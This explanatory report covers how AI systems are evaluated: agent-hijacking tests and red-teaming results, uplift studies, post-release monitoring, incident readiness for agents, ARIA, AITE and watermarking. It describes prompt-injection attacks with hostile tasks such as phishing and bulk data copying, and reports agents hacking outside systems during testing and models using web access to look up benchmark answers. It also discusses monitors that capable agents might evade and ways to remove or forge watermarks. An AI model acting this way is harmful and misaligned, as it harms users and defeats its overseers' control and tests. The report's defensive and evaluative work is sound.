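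All but the crudest of these calculations need the result for each question, so outsiders can't do them if a developer publishes only a total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for developers to release these results in a standard format. The agency could do this even for the 450 enquiries it keeps private, because outsiders could check the intervals using a table that contains only an identifying number for each enquiry and a one or zero for each run.

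## Testing agents under attack, help given to people, and systems in use

When NIST released AI 800-2, its draft on benchmarks, it said guidelines on other kinds of evaluation would follow. An ordinary benchmark measures how well a model works when nobody is trying to make it fail. Someone who releases or buys an AI system may also want to know whether an outsider can take it over, whether it makes people better at a task, and what it does once the public starts using it.

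### Trying to hijack an agent

An agent that reads email or web pages may follow instructions an attacker has planted there, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In January 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes its tests of how easily this happens.

The institute used AgentDojo, open-source software from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank. In each test, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while working on it the agent comes across material containing a hostile instruction. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the hostile task. The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most.

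The strongest attack already in AgentDojo worked 11% of the time. The institute then held a red-teaming exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute. The testers developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tried them on others they had set aside, to check that the attacks worked beyond the tasks they were developed on. The best new attack worked 81% of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know much about the system.

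The model was the same in each test, so the low first figure mostly reflected how old the attacks were. A developer who trains a model to resist the attacks in a public test can get a reassuring score without making the model much safer against new ones.

The institute also found AgentDojo's hostile tasks too mild. It added three more kinds, in which the agent was told to run a program from an untrusted address, copy a user's data in bulk, or send tailored phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often complied with these too. The institute published its additions as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025) so that other testers could build on them.

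### Why one success rate misleads

An attacker who fails can often try again freely. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. A company whose agent answers email from the public would therefore badly underestimate its risk if it judged by the 10% figure alone.

The institute tested this by repeating five hostile tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts were independent, each with a 57% chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost always succeed, and the rate would have risen to nearly 100%. Apparently, some combinations of task and attack failed on every attempt, while others succeeded immediately.

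So an attack success rate of 10% could describe two different agents. With the first, any attack works one time in ten, so an attacker who keeps trying will almost always succeed eventually. With the second, one attack in ten works every time and the rest never do. Repeating a failed attack on the second agent is pointless, but an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it. Testers have to repeat each attack to tell these agents apart, just as they have to repeat the questions in a benchmark.

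An average success rate also doesn't show how much damage each successful attack would do. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The ransom task had a low success rate, but NIST warns against ignoring it for that reason. Running a malicious script was worse because it often succeeded and could enable many other attacks. A buyer should therefore ask for the success rate on each task and the number of attempts.

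### The newer hijacking results

About a year after those tests, CAISI helped analyze a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

That result shows that none of the 13 models was immune, but it doesn't help in choosing between them. With about 19,000 attempts per model on average, even a model that failed once in 5,000 attempts would almost certainly have failed at least once. However, the models differed sharply in how many successful attacks people found, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. In a separate evaluation, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading American ones.

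Attacks that worked on a resistant model were particularly likely to work on weaker models, but not the other way around. This could save testers money, because attacks that beat a strong model make a demanding test for a weaker one. Testing a strong model with attacks written for a weak one gives much less evidence that it is secure. Some attacks worked across many models and settings, perhaps because the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions. The models in the competition are no longer the newest, and testers should expect to repeat this kind of test with each generation.

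Running a stored set of attacks takes little work once somebody has built it. Having skilled people invent new attacks is expensive but realistic, since an attacker would do the same. The simulated settings are less realistic, because a company's own agent has different tools and may have controls outside the model that block a harmful action even after an attacker hijacks the agent.

If Alderway, the fictional retailer with an agent in its mailbox, tries 100 independent attacks and they all fail, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker with 25 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation doesn't cover attacks that Alderway's testers didn't think of, and the failed tests are only weak evidence that those would fail too.

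### Measuring whether a model helps people

Hijacking tests measure the agent, but many decisions about AI depend on what people can do with it. In AI 800-1, its guidance on misuse, NIST tells developers to estimate how much a model would help someone do harm. A benchmark score can't supply that estimate, because even when the model can answer correctly, a novice may ask the wrong question or be unable to carry out the advice.

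NIST published its draft on this subject, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026, and its advice may still change. The usual method, which is much older than the draft, is to assign people at random to work with or without an AI system and compare how they do, as in a drug trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of such studies about what goes wrong.

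Suppose Alderway wants to know whether an AI assistant helps customers repair a hand-pumped water filter. It recruits 80 people and gives 40 of them the assistant.

Participants should resemble the people the question is about. Alderway wants ordinary campers, so professional repairers would be the wrong choice. Participants also differ in how well they use AI, and Paskov and colleagues treat this changing skill as a separate difficulty. A short lesson on the assistant would probably raise the result, so Alderway has to decide whether real customers would get one.

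The other 40 people are the comparison group, and they need something realistic to work with, such as the manual and the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot of this design, in which people with no laboratory experience had either the internet alone or the internet and an AI system. The groups are hard to keep apart. If 10 of Alderway's comparison group secretly used the assistant on their phones and did as well as the people who were meant to have it, a true gain of 20 percentage points would look like 15.

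Paskov and colleagues also raise the problem that the comparison shifts over time. People without the new assistant may have last year's version, or a search engine that answers with AI. As with "marginal risk" in AI 800-1, a series of small gains could hide a large total. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping one comparison group without any AI.

Alderway gives everyone the same filter with the same faulty seal and one hour to fix it. A written quiz would cost less, but a person can pass it and still put the seal in backwards. For dangerous subjects, researchers have to use a harmless task that requires similar skills, and then argue that the result also applies to the dangerous task.

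Before the study starts, Alderway defines success as pumping a liter of water in two minutes without a leak. The person who checks the filters doesn't know who had the assistant. Recording how far each person got would also help, because it would distinguish people who found the fault but ran out of time from those who never opened the case.

Readers need reports to include the raw counts, the uncertainty in the results, the number of people who dropped out, the assistant's exact version and settings, and any training that participants received.

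### What 20 percentage points can mean

In the comparison group, 12 of 40 people (30%) repair the filter. With the assistant, 20 of 40 (50%) do. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40) = 0.107, or 10.7 points.

The 95% interval for the 20-point gain runs from about −1 to +41 points, so the assistant might have more than doubled people's chances or had no effect.

Alderway could have foreseen this. Even if the true gain was 20 points, a study of this size had less than a 50% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero. About 93 people per group would have raised that chance to 80%. At $60 per participant, the larger study would cost about $11,000 instead of $4,800, before staff time and filters. For comparison, the benefits agency in the earlier example could run its 500-question benchmark five times for about $63. A laboratory study with weeks of training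 would cost far more than either.

Suppose instead that 12 people in each group had succeeded. The observed difference would be zero, but the interval would run from about −20 to +20 points. A study this small could not show that the assistant made no difference, because the data would still be compatible with the same 20-point gain.

It can also go out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2025 laboratory study in which AI had failed to make novices more successful. The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. This offered another explanation besides the popular one that beginners lack practical know-how that no text can teach. A 2026 model gave the right advice on points where an earlier one had been wrong.

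That doesn't prove that novices would succeed with the newer model, because the reanalysis didn't repeat the laboratory work and practical skill may still be a barrier. But it makes the 2025 result a poor reason to feel safe about models in late 2026. Researchers needed the transcripts to learn why the help failed.

The greatest weakness of these studies is probably that they are slow. Researchers have to recruit people, run the study and analyze the results, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), an earlier edition of the research by Paskov and colleagues, lists standard task libraries and versioned test infrastructure among the solutions practitioners are developing. With these, a team could at least repeat an old study with a new model and know that only the model and the people had changed.

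A study with people is more realistic than a benchmark, but less realistic than it looks. Paid participants give up after an hour, while a customer far from home or a determined criminal would keep trying for days and ask friends for help.

### Watching systems after release

Neither kind of test shows how a system will handle two million real questions. Users do things that testers didn't expect, the vendor updates the model, and some models can detect a test and may behave differently outside one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what people monitor after release and why it is difficult. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

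They divide monitoring into six kinds. The last column applies them to the fictional agency that uses an AI model to answer questions about benefits.

| Kind of monitoring | What it covers | What the agency could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still does its job | The share of sampled answers that caseworkers mark correct |
| Operational | Whether the service stays steady | Waiting times and failed requests |
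| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Whether applicants understand an answer or phone the office anyway |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Attempts to get at other people's records |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Whether the service keeps the records that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether wrong answers put eligible families off applying |

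Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the papers, and the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. But the counts measure how often people raised a topic, not how serious it is.

The most basic complaint was that practitioners have no trusted standard for monitoring. One workshop participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". People didn't know which commercial monitoring tools anyone had checked, or what to do when a tool flagged something odd. A general tool is hard to build because measures that suit one use may be meaningless in another.

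Another gap is that no one sees the whole system. The developer knows the model but not what the agency's applicants do with the answers, while the agency, which sees the applicants, may not learn that the developer has changed the model. Contracts and privacy law can stop them from sharing what they know, and detailed logs of questions about benefits would reveal a lot about people's lives. Neither can see when staff use their own AI accounts for work. Reports of serious failures are scattered among databases with different criteria, and participants thought the reports depended too much on news coverage.

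Rapid releases and commercial pressure make these problems worse. Human reviewers can't keep up with a service that grows quickly, and a company that pays for monitoring may find problems that its competitors never look for. Each kind of monitoring has its own difficulties, such as noticing gradual drift in a model's answers, combining logs from many computers, or detecting deception. Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor and how much of the monitoring to automate.

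AI 800-4 describes these problems but gives no procedure for solving them. It is useful mainly to researchers and to organizations checking that they haven't forgotten one of the six kinds. An agency that has to start monitoring next month will need to design its own method.

### How much monitoring a small budget buys

The benefits agency could begin by rerunning its 450 private test questions whenever the vendor updates the model. Each run would cost about $11 at the earlier prices. The reruns would catch a sudden drop in quality on familiar questions, but they wouldn't show that applicants had started to ask about a new program.

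For that, caseworkers have to read real conversations. Checking 400 random answers a month at three minutes each would take 20 hours. If the true accuracy is 88%, the monthly figure would have a margin of error of about three points, so the agency would notice a large decline but could easily miss a small one.

Rare mistakes are harder to find. Suppose one answer in 10,000 tells an eligible family not to apply. At two million questions a year, that would affect 200 families. The caseworkers would read 4,800 answers in that year and more likely than not see none of these cases. Finding no wrongful refusals would therefore be weak evidence that there were none. The agency would do better to search for answers that discourage people from applying, and read those.

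An automatic monitor could do the searching, but the agency would need to estimate how many mistakes it misses, for example by planting known ones. If the monitor finds 15 of 20 planted mistakes, it probably misses about a quarter of similar real ones, so 30 genuine alerts would suggest around 40 real mistakes. The estimate fails if the real mistakes are subtler than the planted ones, which they may well be.

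Monitoring is the most realistic of these methods because it observes real users, but the weakest at showing causes. If more families apply after the agency introduces the model, the reason may be the model or a rise in unemployment. Monitoring also finds some harms only after they have happened.

### Preparing for incidents before release

An agent can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Taylor's *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) recounts a series of disclosures in the summer of 2026 that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organizations' systems during testing. In October, NIST's CAISI, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).

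NIST had begun work on AI incidents before that summer. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) says that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to help add AI to existing incident response plans. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The agencies name no particular case in their introduction to the October practices, but the summer's events were probably the immediate cause. The Action Plan dealt with AI failures in general, while the practices focus on agents that exceed their instructions during training and testing, which closely matches what happened that summer.

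The practices in gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) are mainly for organizations that let highly capable agents work on long tasks with little supervision. According to gHale, they matter most for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Testers often remove safeguards to find out the worst a model can do, so the most informative tests may also be the most dangerous.

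The ten practices follow five stages:

1. *Prepare.* Give agents only the access they need, with a short list of permitted network addresses where possible. Use computing environments once and discard them. Restrict communication between agents, block ways for a model to copy its own weights, and build a fast way to stop everything. Agree on how to score the severity of an incident, and hold drills.
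2. *Detect.* Monitor for unexpected activity, and check that the monitors work and that nobody can interfere with them.
3. *Respond.* Collect and keep evidence, limit the damage and shut the activity down.
4. *Recover.* Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
5. *Report.* Coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

Much of this is ordinary computer security, and the agencies refer throughout to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. More unusually, they tell organizations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so an agent will probably find a forgotten password or an open port on a test machine. They also recommend testing the controls with both people and AI systems, but using AI testers only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm a critical system.

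An agent's uninstructed actions are officially a "control incident" if they are significant and get around the operator's limits or oversight. The definition doesn't depend on motive, although news coverage such as Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) called the agents "rogue". An unauthorized payment counts even if no computer was hacked. A hijacking is primarily a different kind of incident, because an attacker directed the agent. Investigators may struggle to tell the two apart at first, which is one reason to keep the evidence.

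The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. For example, an agent might try to reach an outside server and fail only because a router was misconfigured. The developer then learns of a weakness without harm to anyone else. Near-misses should be more common than incidents, so they give developers more to learn from if staff record them.

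Containment costs money and can make a test less realistic. For example, a test that cuts an agent off from the internet can't measure how well it researches questions online. Removing web access sometimes sacrifices less realism than it seems to, since CAISI found that models with web access had used it to look up benchmark answers. When a test needs the network, the agencies recommend sending the traffic through a monitored gateway.

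If a monitor raises no alarms for a month, the agents may have broken no rules, or the monitor may have missed violations. A developer can get some evidence of how well the monitoring works by staging a harmless violation and timing how long staff take to notice and stop it. A good result shows only that staff can catch a violation the developer thought of, carried out at a speed a person chose. A capable agent might act faster and try to hide what it was doing.

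The division of responsibility is also unsettled. In November 2026 NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a report on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants. The report lists clearer roles for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work, along with better sharing of incident information and an update to SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to responding to computer security incidents.

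## Test programmes that outside developers can enter

An organization can run most of the tests described so far on its own. NIST also runs shared evaluations, which any developer can enter. Many developers attempt the same task on the same unseen data, and NIST scores them all in the same way. It then publishes results and holds workshops to plan the next round. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, say this approach reduces overhead, makes results reproducible and helps identify promising research. NIST doesn't set a pass mark or recommend a technique.

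NIST's face recognition tests are among its best-known work on AI, according to Biometric Update. Developers submit software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it keeps private. Because many developers take part, the tests can produce findings that no developer could get by testing only its own product. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. A year later it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched photographs of two different people more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often.

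### What ARIA tested

A chatbot's answer is harder to score than a judgment about whether two photographs show the same person, because the answer's effect depends on what the reader does with it. In May 2024 NIST started ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) to include people in the shared test. NIST says the programme was partly a response to Biden's executive order. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) describes it as research and rules out its use for oversight or certification.

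The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and allergies | Worse service for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | Falsehoods stated with confidence |

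These substitutes let NIST study how people extract forbidden information without risking anyone's real data. But an application that withholds details of a season finale might still reveal a medical record, since a developer may protect the two differently.

An application could break a guardrail by releasing prohibited content or by withholding permitted content, so a TV guide that refused every question would also fail.

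Every application went through three kinds of test:

- *Model testing* used a fixed script to check that the application could do what its developer claimed. The scripts were short, with three prompts on television, five on travel and eight on food.
- *Red teaming* had people try to break the guardrails, for example by getting the travel application to suggest driving from San Diego to Honolulu.
- *Field testing* had people use the application for their own purposes until they felt they had what they needed. They then filled in a questionnaire, which included whether they would cook the meal or take the trip.

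### Who took part

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), reports that five organizations entered seven applications. Developers connected their systems to a common interface and had to be ready for up to 2,000 exchanges per scenario. The testers weren't told which application they were using.

The nonprofit Humane Intelligence helped run the red teaming in September and October 2024. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that it was open to any adult living in the United States and that 457 people enrolled. They argue that a developer's own testers may be too alike and may favor the developer's idea of what counts as harm.

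NIST expected hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers for the full program. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) bases its published scores on questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. NIST had planned to recruit the field testers from federal government volunteers, who may not use a chatbot the way the wider public does.

### From annotations to a score

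According to the pilot report, AI 700-2 (NIST, 2025), seven trained annotators reviewed 508 dialogues. When asked whether the application had broken a guardrail, they answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. NIST also gives "calibrated" counts of 49 yes and 218 no. Violations make up 29% of the definite answers in the original counts and 18% in the calibrated counts. Neither percentage is a failure rate for ordinary use, because the dialogues include attacks by red teamers.

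NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in its Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). The index is meant to show whether an application keeps working across different settings and users' expectations. The pilot version covers only whether an application is valid and reliable, and NIST calculates it in five steps:

1. Convert every annotation and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk.
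2. Summarize the answers to each question across the dialogues.
3. Combine the questions into one score from the annotators and one from the testers.
4. Average those two scores for each kind of test. Model testing has only the annotators' score.
5. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

Most of the summaries are averages, but NIST uses medians for the field testers' own answers. It publishes the whole calculation as a "measurement tree", so readers can trace the overall score down to the individual questions.

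### What the pilot found

The report gives example results for three applications.

| Test | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing columns because each covers a different application and task. The differences between tests within a column are more useful.

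The TV guide did better in scripted testing than with people, who typically gave it middling marks for helpfulness and completeness. The field testers' typical answer on spoilers produced a risk score of 0, while the annotators' score for broken guardrails in field testing was 3.26. The testers may not have recognized spoilers for shows they hadn't seen. The annotators also counted cases where the application withheld permitted information, which the testers' question on spoilers didn't cover.

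The meal planner did much worse on the script than with people. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed faults, that the application may handle single scripted prompts badly, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. They also note that the high scores came from small samples. Because of step 5, those few scripted answers determined the overall score.

In field testing, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for superfluous information, which looks odd because they had little in common. Two annotators made only 65 annotations in that whole category. The similar scores probably reflect the measure more than the applications.

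Greenberg and colleagues say the pilot can't rank models, partly because the scores come with no estimate of uncertainty. NIST had planned for CoRIx to eventually cover all seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in the AI RMF, including security and fairness, but the pilot gives no scores for these. NIST also waited until after testing to match the questions to what it wanted to measure. The questionnaires recorded what people intended to do with an answer, and nobody checked whether they did it.

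### An application that passes the script and fails its users

Suppose a company enters PantryMate, an invented meal planner. Each of eight scripted prompts states a dietary restriction and asks for a recipe in the same message. PantryMate answers all eight correctly and scores 0.2 for model testing.

Twenty field testers then plan a week of dinners for a household with a food allergy. Most mention the allergy once, at the start, before asking a dozen other things. In seven of the 20 dialogues, PantryMate later suggests something the person can't eat, such as satay sauce for a family that avoids peanuts. Only two people notice. The script couldn't have revealed this fault because it never put other questions between the restriction and the request.

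With simplified CoRIx scoring, the results might be:

| Field-testing score | Result |
|---|---|
| Broken guardrails (7 of 20) | 3.5 |
| Basic functionality | 1.0 |
| Response quality | 1.5 |
| Up-to-date information | 1.0 |
| Usefulness | 1.0 |
| Annotators' average | 1.6 |
| Testers' own score | 1.0 |
| Field testing overall | 1.3 |

PantryMate's overall score is 1.3 out of 10 unless red teaming produces a higher number. That looks reassuringly low, even though the application suggested an allergen to a third of its users. Fluent, useful answers offset a dangerous one in the averages, and the testers' good opinion lowers the score further. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief, warns in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number for performance is "often insufficient". A buyer should look for the 3.5 further down the tree. NIST plans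 to explore weighting the questions, which would help if allergens counted much more than style.

The sample is also small. With seven failures in 20 dialogues, the true failure rate among similar users could be from about 15% to 59%. That estimate is precise enough to justify stopping the release, but not to compare PantryMate with a competitor.

### Whether ARIA continues

ARIA continues as a method, but there is no sign of a second round for outside developers. NIST had planned the first full evaluation for spring 2025. The program's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists only material from the pilot. It omits the anonymized dialogues that NIST had planned to release, but it also omits the pilot report, so it may be out of date.

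In March 2026 NIST still listed ARIA among its current work and described it as a source of resources for organizations that evaluate their own systems. On 18 September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. NIST seems to have moved from testing outside developers' applications to teaching developers to test their own. This could reach more organizations, but outside developers lose a neutral tester and common test conditions.

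NIST gives no reason for the change. The revocation of Biden's order may have contributed, as may the cost of recruiting people and annotating their conversations by hand. Reva Schwartz, who had led the program, was working at a private firm by October 2025.

### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST's newer program, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), is closer to the face recognition tests. NIST (2026) announced it on 27 July. Outsiders can enter as data providers or model providers. A data provider supplies a task and a dataset that nobody else can get, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others.

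The first three tests give a model text and an image and require an answer in text, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*.

| Subject | Why it matters | Trials | How NIST scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | Experts now tune these devices largely by trial and error | 641 | Mean squared error, which penalizes large mistakes most |
| Human genome variants | Laboratories need carefully checked data to validate clinical tests | 10,000 | Average error rate |
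| Public safety events | People struggle to watch many cameras at once | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function adds up missed events and false alarms, weighted by how much each matters. TriageAid, the invented hospital model, could score well on simple accuracy and still miss emergencies.

NIST keeps the test data hidden so that developers can't train on it. This works best when the model runs on NIST's own computers. If NIST had to send the images to a developer's server, it would have to trust the developer not to keep copies. Even with hidden data, a developer who enters many versions of a model and advertises the best score will gain a little from luck.

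Anyone who accepts the participation agreement can enter. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, but chooses early data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much effect they could have. The road map (NIST, 2026) has four phases, leading to hundreds of tests, but gives no dates for them.

NIST promises a public leaderboard with each model's name, scores and uncertainty. At launch it had results for one model, an open-source model from fall 2025 that the overview lists only as "Example Model 1". The evaluation period was due to begin in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, but NIST doesn't appear to have posted results for any outside developer's model since then. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar performance on other data and tasks.

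| | ARIA pilot | AITE |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How an application behaves with people, including attackers | How accurately a model does a specialized task |
| Who supplies the tests | NIST | NIST and outside data providers |
| Who enters | Five organizations, with seven applications | Any developer that accepts the rules |
| Human testers | Red teamers and field testers | None in the first three tests |
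| Published results | Example scores, with applications identified by letter | Scores by model and organization, with uncertainty |
| Standing in late 2026 | Pilot finished, planning manual published | Open, still in its first phase |

A hospital could use AITE's genome test to shortlist models, but it would need something like ARIA to find out whether its staff notice when a model is wrong. (NIST also runs the GenAI challenge, a shared evaluation on generating and detecting synthetic content.)

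### Who chooses to enter

Developers who expect a bad result can stay out of both programmes, and they have more reason to avoid AITE because it publishes names. Entrants therefore probably have better products than average, or at least more confidence in them. Measuring the difference would require testing products from developers who stayed out.

A high score also doesn't show that a company behaves responsibly. AITE's first tests measure how well models perform, so a careless company with an excellent vision model could top the leaderboard. A careful company might stay out because it has no staff to spare or its product doesn't fit the test. Amazon, then a prominent seller of face recognition, was missing from NIST's 2019 study and said its cloud service wasn't suited to the test.

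Self-selection does little harm when researchers want to learn which methods work or to try out a new measure like CoRIx. It matters much more when somebody uses the results to describe the market, because five volunteers can't show how often chatbots in general give false travel advice.

NIST can reduce the problem for open-weight models because it can test them without the developer's cooperation, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. It needs that cooperation to test closed models. Buyers could help by asking for a NIST result before they sign a contract, since developers that did not take part would then lose sales.

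### Keeping up with new models

The results of ARIA's pilot came out too late to guide a purchase. Testing ended in October 2024, but the report wasn't published until November 2025. Leading developers release new models every few months.

AITE should be faster because it accepts models continuously and can run the same hidden images through each new one, though its speed will depend on the queue. The tests can become too easy, so NIST plans to add harder tasks as models improve.

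Tests with people are harder to speed up, but some of their findings stay useful longer than others. A developer can fix PantryMate's memory in an afternoon, and findings about that memory would then be out of date. The finding that most users didn't notice the peanuts is partly about people, so it would still be worth knowing a year later. NIST could run scripts and hidden data on every release and repeat the tests with people once a year, or sooner if an application changes a lot.

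## Marking and detecting AI-generated content

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) reviews methods for showing that content is genuine and for detecting synthetic content, which is content that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. For example, a local newspaper might want to show readers that its photograph of a flooded bridge is genuine, while a social platform might want to find fake pictures of the same flood. Biden requested the report in his 2023 order.

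| Method | What it can establish | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Who vouches for a file's history | Makers of cameras and editing software, certificate issuers, and every platform that passes the file on |
| Watermark | That a particular AI tool produced the content | The tool's developer, and whoever runs the watermark detector |
| Fingerprint database | That a file matches one somebody has registered | The organizations that check and register files, and the platforms that look them up |
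| Detector | How closely the content resembles known AI output | Only the person using it |

None of these methods shows whether content is honest. The BBC has used AI to swap the faces of interviewees who needed anonymity, and told viewers it had done so. A genuine photograph of an old flood can mislead people if someone posts it as new.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that accompanies a file, such as when and where somebody took a photograph and how they edited it. The Courier could sign it in four steps:

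1. The camera or editing software records the metadata.
2. The software computes a short fingerprint of the photograph and metadata together, and signs it with a secret key.
3. A certificate issuer that has checked the Courier's identity vouches that the matching public key belongs to the newspaper.
4. A reader's software uses the public key to check the signature, and checks that it trusts the issuer.

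If anyone changes the picture or the metadata after step 2, the check fails. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group, publishes a free specification for this. As of 2024, C2PA had assessed the specification's possible harms mainly itself, and NIST noted that outside experts had concerns about the specification's security and complexity.

A valid signature means that the Courier vouches for the metadata, which may still be wrong. For example, the camera's own AI may have altered the picture, or a thief may have copied the key from a camera. More often the metadata is missing, because many platforms strip it from uploads, partly to protect users' privacy. It is also lost when somebody copies plain text from one document to another. Freelancers and eyewitnesses may have no way to sign the pictures they send to newspapers.

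### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive when a platform strips the metadata. It may be a visible logo or a pattern that only software can find.

One way to watermark text is to influence a language model's choice of each token. Before each choice, software uses the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the model more likely to pick a green token. A detector with the sorting rule can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones by chance. The probability of reaching 140 is less than one in 100 million, so a text with that many almost certainly carries the watermark. But about one in 120 human-written texts of 40 tokens would reach the same share of green by chance.

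Short texts are therefore hard to watermark, and so are answers that leave the model little choice of words, such as the answer to 1 + 1. Paraphrasing also weakens the watermark. In research that NIST cites, repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 20% for texts of about 225 words, but in more practical tests, paraphrasing had little effect on texts longer than about 400 words.

Researchers have proved that software can remove any image watermark that keeps the picture close to an unmarked original. The proof doesn't cover methods that add the mark at the start of generation, but researchers have removed marks made by some of those methods too.

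People can also forge watermarks. In one study, an attacker's text passed as the output of somebody else's watermarked model 80% of the time. Forgery like this could get a developer blamed for content its model never produced. A developer can make forgery harder by keeping the detection key private, but then everyone who wants to check a text has to go through that developer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually turn the watermark off by editing the code that runs the model.

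### Fingerprint databases and abuse imagery

The Courier could also register the photograph's fingerprint in a trusted database. A platform would compute the fingerprint of each upload, look it up, and recover the original metadata even if another site had stripped it.

A cryptographic fingerprint changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it matches only exact copies. A perceptual fingerprint stays similar after cropping or compression, but it sometimes matches unrelated pictures, and a determined person can alter a picture enough to avoid a match. Both kinds are useful only against fakes that someone has already registered, such as an old hoax that keeps coming back.

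Repeated reposting of images is a particular problem for victims of sexual abuse. Organizations share digital fingerprints of confirmed child sexual abuse images so that platforms can block further copies, and by 2024 the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children had started to include fingerprints of AI-generated images. For intimate images of adults, the databases depend mainly on victims reporting them through services such as StopNCII.org, because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

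NIST also describes safeguards that work earlier. Developers can remove abusive material from training data, block requests for it, screen images before the user sees them, and test whether these safeguards work. Any of these steps can fail. The developers of LAION-5B, a widely used image dataset, tried to filter out harmful material, but some real abuse images remained. Testing is legally difficult because producing such an image is generally a crime, and in 2024 US companies had no immunity for tests.

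Provenance marks help these victims less. A fake intimate image humiliates the person in it even if it is marked as AI-generated. An offender could also put a false AI mark on a photograph of a real child to discourage an investigation, so the police can't safely treat a mark as a reason to close a case.

### Detectors and the base-rate problem

Detection is the only one of these methods that works without help from anyone who made or distributed the content. Developers usually train a detector on genuine and synthetic content so that it learns to recognize differences, such as shadows that don't match the light or unusually predictable wording. The detector then scores each new item, and the user decides what score is high enough to flag it.

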